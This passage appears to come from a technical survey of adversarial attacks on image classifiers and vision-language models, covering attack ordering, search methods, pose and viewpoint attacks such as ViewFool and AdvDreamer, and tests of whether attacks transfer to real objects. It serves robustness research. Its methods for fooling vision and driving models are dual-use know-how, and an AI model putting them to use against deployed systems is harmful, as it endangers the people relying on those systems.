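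The order matters because some steps destroy information. Brightness adds a number to every colour value, contrast multiplies every value, and both clip the result to between 0 and 1. For example, suppose two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.7, the brightness change is +0.3 and the contrast factor is 0.7. If the brightness changes first, both pixels reach 1 and the contrast step then makes both 0.7, which erases the difference between them. If the contrast changes first, they become 0.63 and 0.49, and then 0.93 and 0.79, so the classifier can still detect an edge. The order affects the result even without clipping, since a pixel of 0.2 ends at 0.35 with brightness first and 0.44 with contrast first.

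Six attacks have 720 possible orders, and an order has no gradient because it cannot change by a small amount. Hsiung and colleagues therefore use a table of weights z_ij, which describe how strongly attack j belongs in position i. They build a substitute image in which every position blends the results of all the attacks:

x_i = Σ_j z_ij · A_j(x_(i−1)).

The blended image is differentiable with respect to the table of weights. After each gradient step, the method rescales the table so that every row and column sums to 1, and then picks the order that best fits the weights. As with SoftRas, the gradient is computed on a blended image that the target model will never receive, so the chosen order may not be the most damaging to the model.

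Searching for the order still made the attack stronger. Under the five attacks other than the pixel attack, a normally trained ResNet-50 classified 59.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the order was random and 44.2% when the method chose it. On ImageNet the figures were 31.2% and 20.6%. Adding the pixel attack brought accuracy to zero in both cases, so the order then makes no visible difference unless the model has some defence against pixel changes.

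Hsiung's team also added the attacks one by one on ImageNet, choosing the order each time. The network classified 76.1% of the original images correctly.

| Attacks available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9% |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation | 33.4% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast | 21.1% |
| All five and pixel changes | 0.0% |

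Changing hue alone, a single number, caused a loss of 25 percentage points. Hue is also awkward for gradient methods. Laidlaw and Feizi tried a hue-based colour space, found that the conversion from RGB has a highly discontinuous derivative, and replaced it with an approximation.

Hsiung's method optimises each attack's parameter separately, while Laidlaw and Feizi fix the order of the attacks and adjust all the parameters together. Joint optimisation can find a brightness that fools the model only after a particular colour change, but it doesn't explore other orders. With either method, limits that keep an image recognisable when each change is applied alone may not do so when the changes are combined. For example, a person who can recognise a bird in a dark photograph or a faded one might not recognise it in a photograph that is dark, faded and sideways.

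### Parameters, readability and labels

| Attack | Adjustable numbers | What a person can read from them | Main risk to the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warping (stAdv) | 2 per pixel: 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 image, 178,802 at 299 by 299 | A map of arrows; a single arrow means little | Bent strokes or outlines turn one shape into another |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 46,875 in RGB or 49,152 in CIELUV, whatever the image size | Which colours became which | Classes that depend on colour |
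| Face attributes | 1 to 6 | Named changes, though each may bring others with it | The edit changes the attribute the classifier predicts |
| Procedural textures (RenderAttack) | The sliders of each graph | Settings that an artist would recognise | The pattern hides the object |
| Composition without pixel changes | 5, and an order | A short list of familiar edits | Harmless edits add up |

A flow field for a grey digit has 1,568 numbers, twice the number of pixels, so stAdv counts as a structured attack because of its formula and penalty, not because it has few parameters. The same is true of recolouring on small images. In both cases, the penalty's weight determines how much freedom the attacker has, so two attacks with the same formula but different weights are different threat models.

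Using fewer parameters makes an attack easier to describe, but does not make it less likely to change the image's correct label. Changing a single age parameter can alter a whole face, while thousands of tiny displacements may leave a photograph looking untouched. Whether the label stays correct also depends on the task. A yellow banana turned green is still a banana, but the correct answer changes for a system that sorts fruit by ripeness. Asking people whether the image looks realistic would not reveal this error, because a green banana looks real. Participants need to say what the picture shows, as they did in the MeshAdv study, and answer the same question as the classifier.

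## When does the gradient help, and when is plain search better?

An attacker who controls only three numbers can try a thousand combinations and keep the most damaging one. If the attacker can move every vertex of a mesh, there are far too many combinations to try, and the attack needs a gradient. Many attacks fall between these cases, and the best method depends on how much compute each one takes, how many of the allowed settings fool the model, and how the loss varies from one setting to another.

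### What each method costs

A grid search that tries 10 values for each of k parameters needs 10^k renders. Central differences, which estimate each slope by moving one parameter slightly up and slightly down, need 2k renders for every step of the attack. Backpropagation takes a small multiple of the compute for one render, whatever k is.

| What the attacker controls | Parameters | Grid, in total | Central differences, per step | Backpropagation, per step |
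|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift of a photograph | 3 | 1,000 | 6 | a few |
| Position and angle of a 3D object | 6 | 1,000,000 | 12 | a few |
| Three lamps, four numbers each | 12 | 10^12 | 24 | a few |
| Light as spherical harmonics | 147 | 10^147 | 294 | a few |
| A mesh of 10,000 vertices | 30,000 | 10^30,000 | 60,000 | a few |

At a thousand renders per second, the grid for three lamps would take about 32 years. One central-difference step for the mesh would take a minute, so an attack of 100 steps would take an hour and 40 minutes. Zeng and colleagues used Blender to rotate and shift objects because their differentiable renderer did not support these changes. To save time, they updated only a random subset of the parameters at each step.

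Backpropagation has two drawbacks that the table doesn't show. It has to keep intermediate results in memory, and it needs a differentiable renderer, which may be much slower than an ordinary one.

The attacker can also try random settings. If a share p of the allowed settings fools the model, the chance that at least one of n random tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each random try has a 20% chance of causing a failure, ten independent tries have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If each has a 1% chance, ten tries have a 10% chance. The number of parameters doesn't directly affect this calculation, so random search can work well with many parameters if failures are common. With thousands of parameters, failures are usually rare because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. For small steps with k parameters, a random direction typically changes the loss by about 1/√k as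 much as a step of the same length along the gradient, which is 41% for six parameters and 0.6% for 30,000.

### A correct gradient that leads nowhere

Suppose the attacker can rotate a picture by an angle θ between −30° and 30°, and the model's loss is

L(θ) = 0.4 · exp(−((θ − 8)/5)²) + 1.5 · exp(−((θ + 20)/5)²).

The loss has a low peak at 8° and a high one at −20°. If the model chooses between two labels, it makes an error when the loss exceeds 0.69, because the right label's probability is then below one half. The low peak stays below this threshold, but the loss around the high peak exceeds it between about −24.4° and −15.6°, which is 15% of the allowed range.

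A gradient attack that starts from the unrotated picture climbs to 8° and stops. The gradient is exact at every step, so the renderer errors described earlier don't cause this failure. An attack from a random start reaches the high peak only if it begins below about −5.4°, which happens 41% of the time. Testing ten random angles without gradients finds an error 79% of the time. If ten gradient attacks start from random angles, at least one succeeds 99.5% of the time, but they require far more computation.

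### Rotating and shifting photographs

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) ran this comparison on real classifiers in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. Their attacker could rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by about 10% of its size in each direction. They used the same bilinear interpolation as stAdv, so they could compute the gradient for the rotation angle and both shifts.

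They compared PGD, run for 200 steps from a random start, with two methods that used no gradient. One tried ten random transformations and kept the most damaging. The other tried every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in all. The table shows the accuracy of normally trained networks under each attack, along with their average accuracy after a single random transformation.

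| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random transformation. Trying ten random transformations lowered it far more, and required only ten forward passes and no access to the network's internals.

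The random results also show that vulnerability varies widely between images. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 39% chance of being misclassified under a random transformation, fewer than 1% would be classified correctly in all ten tries, but 20% were. Engstrom's team found that most images were misclassified under only a few of the transformations on the grid, while a sizeable minority were misclassified under at least a fifth of them.

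When the team plotted the loss against rotation and shift, they saw many local peaks too low to cause an error. MNIST had fewer of these peaks but had large flat regions where the gradient gave little guidance. The angles that fooled a network often formed several separate ranges. In the pixel attacks of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, the final losses clustered tightly across random starts. The number of parameters probably explains part of the difference. An attack with three parameters is stuck once changing any of them lowers the loss, whereas a pixel attack has thousands of other directions in which the loss may still rise.

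Rotation and shifting also push parts of the picture out of the frame, and this loss of information could cause errors. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around each image so that nothing was lost, and trained new networks on these images. Grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 15.38% on ImageNet.

### Turning an object in 3D

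Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, and varied three angles and three position coordinates. Inception-v3 recognised 83% of these objects in ordinary views. In random poses, with any rotation and a wide range of distances, it recognised the median object only 3.09% of the time. Some of these poses would also be hard for a person to recognise, so not every failure is an adversarial example.

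Small changes could also cause errors. Starting from poses that the network classified correctly, the team changed one parameter at a time and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically about 10° for yaw (turning left or right), 8° for pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and 9° for roll (tilting sideways). A sideways movement of two pixels could be enough.

When almost every random pose causes an error, an untargeted attack needs no optimisation. Alcorn's team therefore compared search methods on targeted attacks. For each object, they chose the 50 wrong labels that random search had produced most often, then made 50 runs at each label. Each run started from the best of 300 random poses and continued for 100 iterations.

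| Method | Median share of runs that reached the target | Median probability of the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Gradient from central differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradient from a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Central differences did best, but they used 1,800 renders per run, compared with 100 for random search. The team represented each angle by its sine and cosine, which gave nine parameters and therefore 18 renders per step, while random search tried one new pose per iteration. The choice of targets favoured random search, though, because it had already reached all of them.

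The 32% figure comes from Kato's renderer, whose gradients do not match the images it produces. Alcorn and colleagues found these gradients noisy, and they warn that the result is not directly comparable with the ordinary renderer's because the lighting and mesh detail also differed. The ordinary renderer was also several orders of magnitude faster. The experiment is good evidence against using Kato's renderer for pose attacks, but it predates nvdiffrast, which is faster and more accurate at edges.

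Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% and ResNet-50 99.4%. AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so its result is little evidence of transfer. A test on the detector YOLOv3 is more informative because it compares poses that Inception-v3 got right with poses it got wrong. YOLOv3 recognised 81% of the former and only 24.5% of the latter, so many poses are difficult for both models.

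### Searching for a region of bad viewpoints

A single viewpoint that fools a classifier is of limited use to an attacker who cannot place a camera exactly, so *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) searches for a whole region of such viewpoints. It fits a NeRF to 100 pictures of each object and varies a list v of the camera's three angles and three position coordinates.

A NeRF is differentiable, but backpropagating through it can take a lot of memory. Rendering an image of 400 by 400 pixels with 128 sample points per ray requires more than 20 million evaluations of the network, and backpropagation has to store the intermediate results. Dong's team found that this took over 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. They used an evolution strategy instead, which needs only the loss for each rendered image and therefore also works on a black-box classifier.

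Their method draws viewpoints from a probability distribution p(v) and adjusts the distribution to maximise

E[ L(f(R(v)), y) ] + λ · H(p).

The first term is the average loss over viewpoints drawn from p. The second is a weight λ times the entropy H(p) = −E[log p(v)], which grows as the distribution spreads out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would shrink to a single viewpoint, because the average loss can't exceed the highest loss.

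To draw a viewpoint, the method first draws u = μ + σε for each coordinate, where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution. It then passes u through a tanh curve, which keeps the viewpoint within the allowed range. To increase the average loss, it moves μ and σ in proportion to

μ: the average of L · σ · ε,

σ: the average of L · σ · (ε² − 1)/2.

For example, let σ be 0.5 and suppose that four draws of ε give these losses.

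| ε | Loss | L · σ · ε | L · σ · (ε² − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.31 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.38 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.25 |

With a step size of 0.1, μ rises by 0.0625, towards the viewpoints with high loss. The spread σ rises by 0.025 because the highest loss occurred far from the centre. The entropy term widens the distribution further and keeps its centre away from the limits of the allowed range.

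ViewFool drew 50 viewpoints per step for 100 steps, or 5,000 renders per object. Central differences would have needed only 12 renders per step for six parameters. But they measure the slope at a single viewpoint, while ViewFool measures the slope of an average over a region, which makes it less likely to get stuck on a narrow peak.

Dong and colleagues tested ViewFool on 100 synthetic objects. ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of random viewpoints, and ViewFool raised this to 92% without the entropy term and 89% with it (λ = 0.01). The 54% is an average over 100 viewpoints per object, so a random search that kept the worst viewpoint would probably find at least one failure for most objects within a few tries. ViewFool's advantage is that it finds a region where nearly every viewpoint fails.

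The weight λ controls how large that region is.

| λ | Typical spread in yaw | Errors across the region | Errors at its centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6° | 92.0% | 96% |
| 0.001 | 15.7° | 90.6% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 21.6° | 88.8% | 98% |
| 1 | 23.9° | 77.0% | 92% |

Increasing λ from 0 to 0.01 made the region almost five times as wide in yaw but reduced the error rate within it by only three percentage points. The wider region also transferred better from the NeRF to the original 3D model. In renders of that model from the central viewpoint, ResNet-50 misclassified 91% of objects with λ = 0.01 and 87% with λ = 0.

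They then fitted NeRFs to eight real objects and filmed each one from around its worst viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of them, including a school bus, a shoe and a keyboard. It recognised the eighth, an orange, in every frame. An orange looks much the same from all sides, and Alcorn's team found that the network recognised ball-shaped objects in far more poses.

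ViewFool's distribution has only one centre, so a single run describes one cluster of bad viewpoints and may miss others. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) makes this criticism and adds that the method is slow. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) replace the single distribution with a mixture of several and use it to generate training viewpoints.

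*RenderBender* describes an attack by Shahreza and Marcel that also searches for a viewpoint. The attack reconstructs a 3D face from the numerical template stored by a face-recognition system, then optimises the camera's rotation to find a pose that the system accepts as the target person.

### Pose attacks on vision-language models

*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system, AdvDreamer, that needs only one photograph of each object, whereas ViewFool needs many. AdvDreamer cuts the object out of the photograph and fills in the background. A pretrained network builds a 3D version of the object, which the attacker can rotate, shift and resize with six parameters. A diffusion model then puts the object back into the scene.

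Ruan's team considered gradients through this chain of networks too unreliable and used CMA-ES, another evolution strategy. In each round, AdvDreamer generates images for a batch of random poses, keeps the ten poses whose images least match the correct label, and then selects the five whose images look most natural. The average of those five poses becomes the new centre of the search, and the method adapts the spread in each direction. The attack had stopped improving after 15 rounds. It took 0.28 hours per photograph on one graphics card.

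OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 classified 98.0% of the original ImageNet photographs correctly, 62.6% after random pose changes and 54.0% after pose changes drawn from the distribution AdvDreamer optimised. At the centre of that distribution, the model's accuracy was 18.0%. In ViewFool, poses from across the whole region lowered accuracy almost as much as the pose at its centre. AdvDreamer's worst poses therefore seem to occupy a much smaller part of the region it finds than ViewFool's do.

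The team also tested GPT-4o on poses found with an OpenAI CLIP model. GPT-4o answered 75.4% of questions correctly on the original photographs, 56.3% after random pose changes and 50.3% on the worst poses. Random changes alone caused about three quarters of the loss. Some of that loss may come from rebuilding the image rather than the pose change, because the original photographs were not rebuilt.

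In a test with 12 real objects, OpenCLIP recognised all of them in ordinary photographs and none in AdvDreamer's generated images. When the team placed the real objects in the same poses and filmed them, OpenCLIP's accuracy was 51.3%. The poses therefore cause errors without any generated image, but much less often. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between generated and real images and to imprecise camera settings.

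They also collected 215 of these images into a benchmark. Most of the 13 vision-language models tested on it, all from 2024 or earlier, answered fewer than half the questions correctly. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) reports a broader weakness to basic visual changes.

Other attacks optimise a surface pattern and treat the viewpoint as uncertain. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* varies the camera angle while it optimises a car's texture. The attack succeeded 78% of the time at 5 metres and 56% at 10 metres, where the camera captures less of the pattern's detail. It also weakened as the camera's pitch angle fell from 67.5° to 22.5°.

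### Choosing a method

With up to about three parameters, a grid search is feasible and gives the most complete map of where the model fails, provided that the grid spacing is finer than the failure regions. With four to a few dozen, random search is a sensible first step. If the model fails at many settings, random search will find them quickly. If it fails at few, the best random settings are good starting points for central differences or an evolution strategy. With hundreds of parameters or more, the attacker usually needs optimization with backpropagated gradients, run from several starting points.

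These boundaries are rough, and the shape of the loss can matter more than the number of parameters. The face edits of Joshi and colleagues had at most six controls, and the gradient attack beat ten random settings in most cases but did much worse in one. The gradient is also of little use if the renderer returns zero or misleading slopes for a parameter, or if the parameter is a choice between options, such as the order of several edits.

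Many attacks combine a few parameters that affect the whole image with thousands that have local effects, and the two groups suit different methods. An attacker who controls the pose and texture of a car can search over poses and optimise the texture by gradient for each promising one. The camouflage attack is divided similarly, but the attacker cannot choose the viewpoint and has to find a pattern that works across many viewpoints.

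### Why a failed gradient attack is weak evidence

Even with an accurate gradient, an attack that finds no error may have stopped at a low local maximum, started in a flat region or run out of steps.

Engstrom and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on randomly rotated and shifted images. It classified 65.96% of unaltered images correctly, and 66.05% when PGD chose the rotations and shifts. An evaluator who relied on PGD would conclude that rotations and shifts did not reduce the network's accuracy, but grid search reduced it to 32.90%.

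A weak attack can also make the less robust of two models look more robust. On MNIST, when PGD was used to find rotations and shifts, accuracy was 79.84% for the normal network and 81.23% for one trained against pixel attacks. Under grid search, accuracy was 26.02% for the normal network and 1.20% for the other.

If a random search tries n independent settings and the model answers correctly on all of them, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than about 3/n of the allowed range, which is 1% for 300 settings. Taking 300 gradient steps gives no such bound, because each step depends on the one before and they may all lead to the same peak. But the remaining 1% may still contain settings that a determined attacker could find, so an evaluator should count an image as robust only if it survives both random search and a gradient attack.

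## Do the parameters explain why the model failed?

A successful attack on a scene gives the parameter values at which the model fails, and researchers often present these values as an explanation of the failure. Zeng and colleagues argue that nobody can diagnose a failure from separate pixel changes, whereas a slight rotation or a change of light may reveal a specific weakness. This argument uses "interpretable" in several senses, and many attacks are interpretable only in the weakest one.

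### Names, readable changes and causes

A parameter can be interpretable because it has a physical name, such as the height of a lamp, and a change can be interpretable because a person can read it, as in "the lamp moved 20 degrees to the left". The strongest claim, that the change identifies the cause of the error, requires an evaluator to show at least that changing this parameter alone produces the error and that changing it back removes the error.

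The angle of a single lamp can satisfy all three meanings. An attack on a mesh of 10,000 vertices changes 30,000 coordinates, and although each has a physical name, the list is too long for a person to interpret. A picture of the displacements may show that most of them are on an aeroplane's tail, but undoing them all would show only that the shape mattered. Texture maps have the same problem, because a single value in one explains nothing.

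Even when a change is easy to describe, the cause of the model's failure may remain unclear. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used a genetic algorithm, which generates new settings from the best earlier ones, to place their triangle of coloured light. The model may fail because the triangle obscures a feature, changes its colour or adds a sharp edge. Finding out which requires varying one of these while keeping the others fixed.

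### Undoing an attack one group at a time

Zeng's team ran this kind of test on attacks they had computed in Blender. They divided the 14 parameters into four groups: light, rotation, position and colour. Each group could be on or off, which gave 2⁴ = 16 versions of the scene, from the original to the full attack. They rendered every version and recorded the network's output.

Zeng and colleagues discuss three images. In the first, changing colour and rotation together did about as much damage as the two separate effects combined. In the second, rotation alone had little effect, but adding it to the colour change caused a drop of 26%. They call this a drop in accuracy, though for a single image it presumably means a drop in confidence in the correct label. The second image was especially sensitive to colour, while the third was sensitive to rotation. They conclude that different images are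 vulnerable to different kinds of change.

The apparent interaction between colour and rotation may come from measuring their effects as changes in confidence. Suppose the network has two possible labels, and its confidence in the correct one is p, so the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose also that a rotation always lowers the log-odds by 2 and a colour change always lowers them by 5.

| Change | Log-odds | Confidence |
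|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 99.8% |
| Rotation | 4 | 98.2% |
| Colour | 1 | 73.1% |
| Both | −1 | 26.9% |

Rotation causes a drop of less than 2 percentage points on its own and 46 after the colour change, even though its effect on the log-odds is the same in both cases. An evaluator should therefore check both percentage points and log-odds before concluding that a network is sensitive to a particular combination of transformations.

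The test also needs a successful attack, and Zeng's team had few in Blender. The number of renders grows quickly with the number of groups, and 20 groups would need about a million. With thousands of vertices, someone has to decide how to group them, and the explanation depends on that choice.

The team also tried to explain pixel attacks in physical terms by searching for surface normals, light and material that would reproduce the attacked images. For AlexNet, the search barely reduced the difference between the attacked and rendered images. The rendered image kept the wrong label in only 8 cases, and in the great majority the network returned to the correct one. The search used only three step sizes and two optimisers, so it may have missed suitable scenes.

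### Testing a hypothesis about a model

An evaluator can also start with a suspected weakness and design scenes to test it. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for this. The user supplies 3D objects and backgrounds and chooses which properties to vary, such as pose, zoom, texture or time of day. Blender renders the combinations, and the tool records the model's answers. The tool needs no gradients, and Leclerc's team used it mainly to measure average performance, not to find the worst case.

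One study tested a ResNet-18 on objects from 16 ImageNet classes. Replacing an object's surface with an animal skin lowered accuracy by 90% to 95% on images the network had classified correctly, and its new answers usually matched the skin better than the shape. Other failures depended on a combination of settings. The network generally recognised an orange at double zoom, but not in one brightly lit mountain scene.

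A readable parameter can suggest the wrong cause of a failure. In tests of a coffee mug against 408 backgrounds, accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges, which suggests that clutter was the problem. Unfamiliar surroundings are an unlikely explanation, because the worst backgrounds tended to be indoor and city scenes, where mugs are common, and the best were skies, fields and mountains.

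The network also did worse when the inside of the mug was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, and suspected that the network relied on it. They wrote a control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, then varied the mixture at fixed viewpoints. The network gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. Coffee made "coffee mug" more likely, water shifted the answers towards "bucket", and milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle".

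This is good evidence that the liquid affected the answer, because nothing else in the scene changed. The explanation involving the training photographs is less certain, since the team did not retrain the network on empty mugs. The network also recognised this mug in only 13.4% of simple views on a white background, so small changes may have altered its answer more easily than they would for a familiar object.

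To test whether these failures also occurred outside Blender, the team recreated scenes in a real room and photographed them. For each object, they chose five scenes the network had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. The network's success or failure on the photographs matched the simulation 85% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill.

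Scanning may partly explain the failures. Leclerc and colleagues note that 3D scans tend to record reflections as part of an object's colour. When a scanned hammer turns, any recorded reflection turns with it, so a misplaced highlight may cause a failure that seems to come from the rotation. The team adjusted the surfaces by hand to reduce such errors.

### Checking a diagnosis against a known cause

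A diagnosis is hard to verify when nobody knows the true cause. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, trained networks with deliberate defects and tested whether a statistical analysis could find them. The method generalises Zeng's subset test. It varies several scene factors according to a plan and computes for each factor

F = (variation in loss between the factor's settings) / (variation in loss within each setting).

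An F value near 1 means that the factor has no detectable effect on its own. In one training set, a simple shape could always be identified from its horizontal position, and the images covered only a few of the 40 possible orientations. The analysis detected both defects, with F = 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for horizontal position. But the size of the shape, which Sarkar had not altered, had an F of 5.8, higher than that for horizontal position.

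The position defect scored low because it depends on both shape and position. The network errs when the two conflict. Each position conflicts with some shapes but not others, so the positions look almost equally difficult when averaged over shapes. Sarkar acknowledges that failures involving interactions may need larger designs and an analysis that covers several factors at once.

Another test showed that a parameter's name can be misleading. In a faulty image generator, the "style" setting also changed an object's size, making rough shapes 30% larger and sketchy ones 21% smaller. With the fault, F rose from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and fell from 11.4 to 3.6 for size. An evaluator who trusted the names would have blamed style for failures caused by size. Sarkar could detect the fault by comparing the generator with one that did not have it, but someone using a diffusion model would rarely have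 a fault-free version for comparison.

*MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim et al., 2026) used regression to estimate how much nine camera, lighting and background-colour factors contributed to the failures of 20 ImageNet classifiers. Camera distance and elevation mattered most for nearly all the classifiers. The test covered 100 of the 560 classes in the full collection of 2,618 3D models, with 5,000 rendered images per model.

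Before the analysis, Galella and colleagues found at least one view of each of the 2,618 objects that a standard classifier recognised, though five elongated objects needed a closer camera. This rules out 3D models that are unrecognisable from every view, but it does not show that a person could recognise every view in the test. An object covers fewer pixels when the camera moves away, so some of the effect of distance may come from lost detail. The ranking of the factors also depends on the range over which each one varies, because a factor with a wider range can cause more errors.

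### From one failure to a region

A single parameter setting that causes an error does not show how common errors are. In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) use the term "semantic counterexample" for a small change to a scene that causes an error. They adapted three pixel attacks to Redner, a differentiable path tracer, and used them against a VGG-16 trained on 12 classes of rendered objects. They also sampled rotations at random and with Halton sampling, which spreads points evenly over a range.

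| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% |
| Strongest of the three gradient attacks | 48.5% |
| Random, up to 17° | 83.0% |
| Halton, up to 17° | 75.7% |
| Random, up to 43° | 58.2% |
| Halton, up to 43° | 27.4% |

Halton sampling over the wide range lowered accuracy the most, but it took five times as many trials to find an effective counterexample. The 27.4% is therefore probably not the accuracy on a typical rotation within 43°. The drop in accuracy also varied between classes. Under the strongest gradient attack, accuracy fell from 96.9% to zero for buses but only from 99.9% to 88.3% for aeroplanes.

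Thirty survey participants named the objects in the counterexamples correctly 98% of the time and rated the changes 6.35 out of 10 for realism on average. The model's errors were therefore real failures. However, each attack changed several parameters together, so the counterexamples do not show which change caused the error unless subsets of the changes are also tested.

Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, mapped the failures directly by using Kato's renderer to view 100 objects from all sides and various heights, with about 4,000 images per object. The maps contain what they call traps, small areas of failure surrounded by viewpoints at which the network is confident. For one teapot, a small turn reduced Inception-v3's confidence from 100% to almost zero. An attack that reports only the worst viewpoint doesn't show whether that viewpoint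 lies in a trap or in a large region of failure.

Such a map is a grid search, so its cost rules it out beyond a few parameters. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore start at one viewpoint and enlarge a box around it for as long as the network remains confident. In one dimension, the simplest version of their method minimises

L(a, b) = −∫ f(u) du + (λ/2)(b − a)²,

where the box runs from a to b, the integral covers the box and f(u) is the confidence in the correct label. The slope with respect to b is −f(b) + λ(b − a), so the right edge moves outwards while f(b) is greater than λ(b − a). If f were 0.9 everywhere and λ were 0.1, the box would stop at a width of 9 without having met a failure. Two other versions reduce this problem by comparing confidence inside the box with confidence just outside it.

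With n parameters, the method evaluates the network at the box's 2ⁿ corners, so each step needs 4 images for two angles and 256 for eight parameters. This takes far less computation than a full map but is still impossible for a detailed mesh. The corners can also miss a small region where the network fails inside a supposedly robust box.

| Network | Average robust region, as a share of the range | Error rate on ImageNet |
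|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| Inception-v3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

Inception-v3 was the most accurate network on ordinary photographs but had the smallest robust regions. ResNet-50's lead in robustness is less convincing because Hamdi and Ghanem selected objects partly by ResNet's average confidence in them.

They also averaged the maps of several networks and attributed the remaining failures to viewpoints missing from ImageNet. But networks may share failures for other reasons. A cup seen from directly above is hard to identify regardless of the training data, and all the networks received images from the same renderer.

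### One image, several explanations

Different scenes can produce the same image. Take the two white pixels from the earlier lighting example, with normals (0, 0, 1) at A and (0.6, 0, 0.8) at B. A lamp straight ahead gives them brightnesses of 1 and 0.8. An attacker who wants to darken B to 0.74 without changing A has three options:

- tilt the surface at B by about 0.1 radians;
- paint B slightly grey, so that it reflects 92.5% of the light;
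- change the lamp vector from (0, 0, 1) to (−0.1, 0, 1), which gives B a brightness of 0.6 · (−0.1) + 0.8 = 0.74.

The network receives the same two pixels whichever option the attacker used, so its answer cannot depend on that choice. The network can fail when the lamp in the scene moves, but that does not show that it has a weakness specific to light.

Other pixels can help distinguish between the explanations. At a pixel C with normal (−0.6, 0, 0.8), moving the lamp raises the brightness from 0.8 to 0.86, while the changes at B do not affect it. But if the attacker can also tilt or paint C, the ambiguity returns. Limiting the attack to a few parameters removes the ambiguity by ruling out the alternatives in advance. This makes the explanation clearer, but it leaves out any cause that the evaluator did not include as a parameter.

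The renderer can also be part of the cause. An optimiser searches for a high loss, whether it comes from a plausible scene or a rendering error. In a renderer without shadows, for example, the bottom of a deep fold stays unrealistically bright, and an attack that relies on this brightness will look like an attack on shape. Rendering the result in another program helps check for this. Most MeshAdv shapes still caused errors in Mitsuba, but they rarely produced the intended label, so the shapes alone did not explain why the networks had predicted that label for images from Kato's renderer.

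### Diagnosing vision-language models

Recent tests of vision-language models also use controlled scenes. *BYO-Eval* (2025) varies synthetic images to test counting, identification and localisation in models such as GPT-4.1. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) combines changes to the scene with measurements inside a model. In its hardest task, a model receives two opposite views of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and must count the blocks of each colour. People gave completely correct answers 93.3% of the time, while the best of 16 models did so 7.2% of the time.

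One of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 3.0% on the 3D objects and 52.4% when the same blocks appeared as separate flat tiles. Most of the errors on the tiles came from confusing gold and yellow. Treating them as one colour raised the tile score to 89.8%, but the 3D score only to 6.0%. The 3D presentation was therefore a major cause of failure. With the tiles, no block hid another, the model did not have to combine two views, and the layout was simpler. The comparison does not show which of these differences mattered most.

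The researchers then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to recover the counts from the visual features that Qwen3.5-27B passes to its language model. The probe was completely correct for 65.0% of the 3D objects. For many objects, then, the language model received the information needed for a correct answer but failed to use it. The researchers had found which inputs were difficult by changing the scene, but they needed access to the model's internal features to locate this failure.

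## Do attacks computed in a renderer work on real objects?

Attacks computed in a renderer can fool a model that receives photographs of a real object, but they are usually weaker than in the renderer. The camouflage from *R-PGA* lowered a car detector's score by 96% in a driving simulator and by 69% in photographs of a toy car. Even switching renderers can weaken an attack. Only about 60% of MeshAdv's shapes still caused errors when rendered in Mitsuba. Most of the physical evidence concerns patterns on vehicles, and the vehicle tests described below used scale models, so the effect on full-size cars remains unknown.

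### What the renderer leaves out

Changing the pattern on a surface doesn't move any edges in the image, so an attacker optimising the pattern gets an accurate gradient for the rendered image. But the detector will receive a photograph of the printed pattern, which also depends on the printer, the lighting and the camera.

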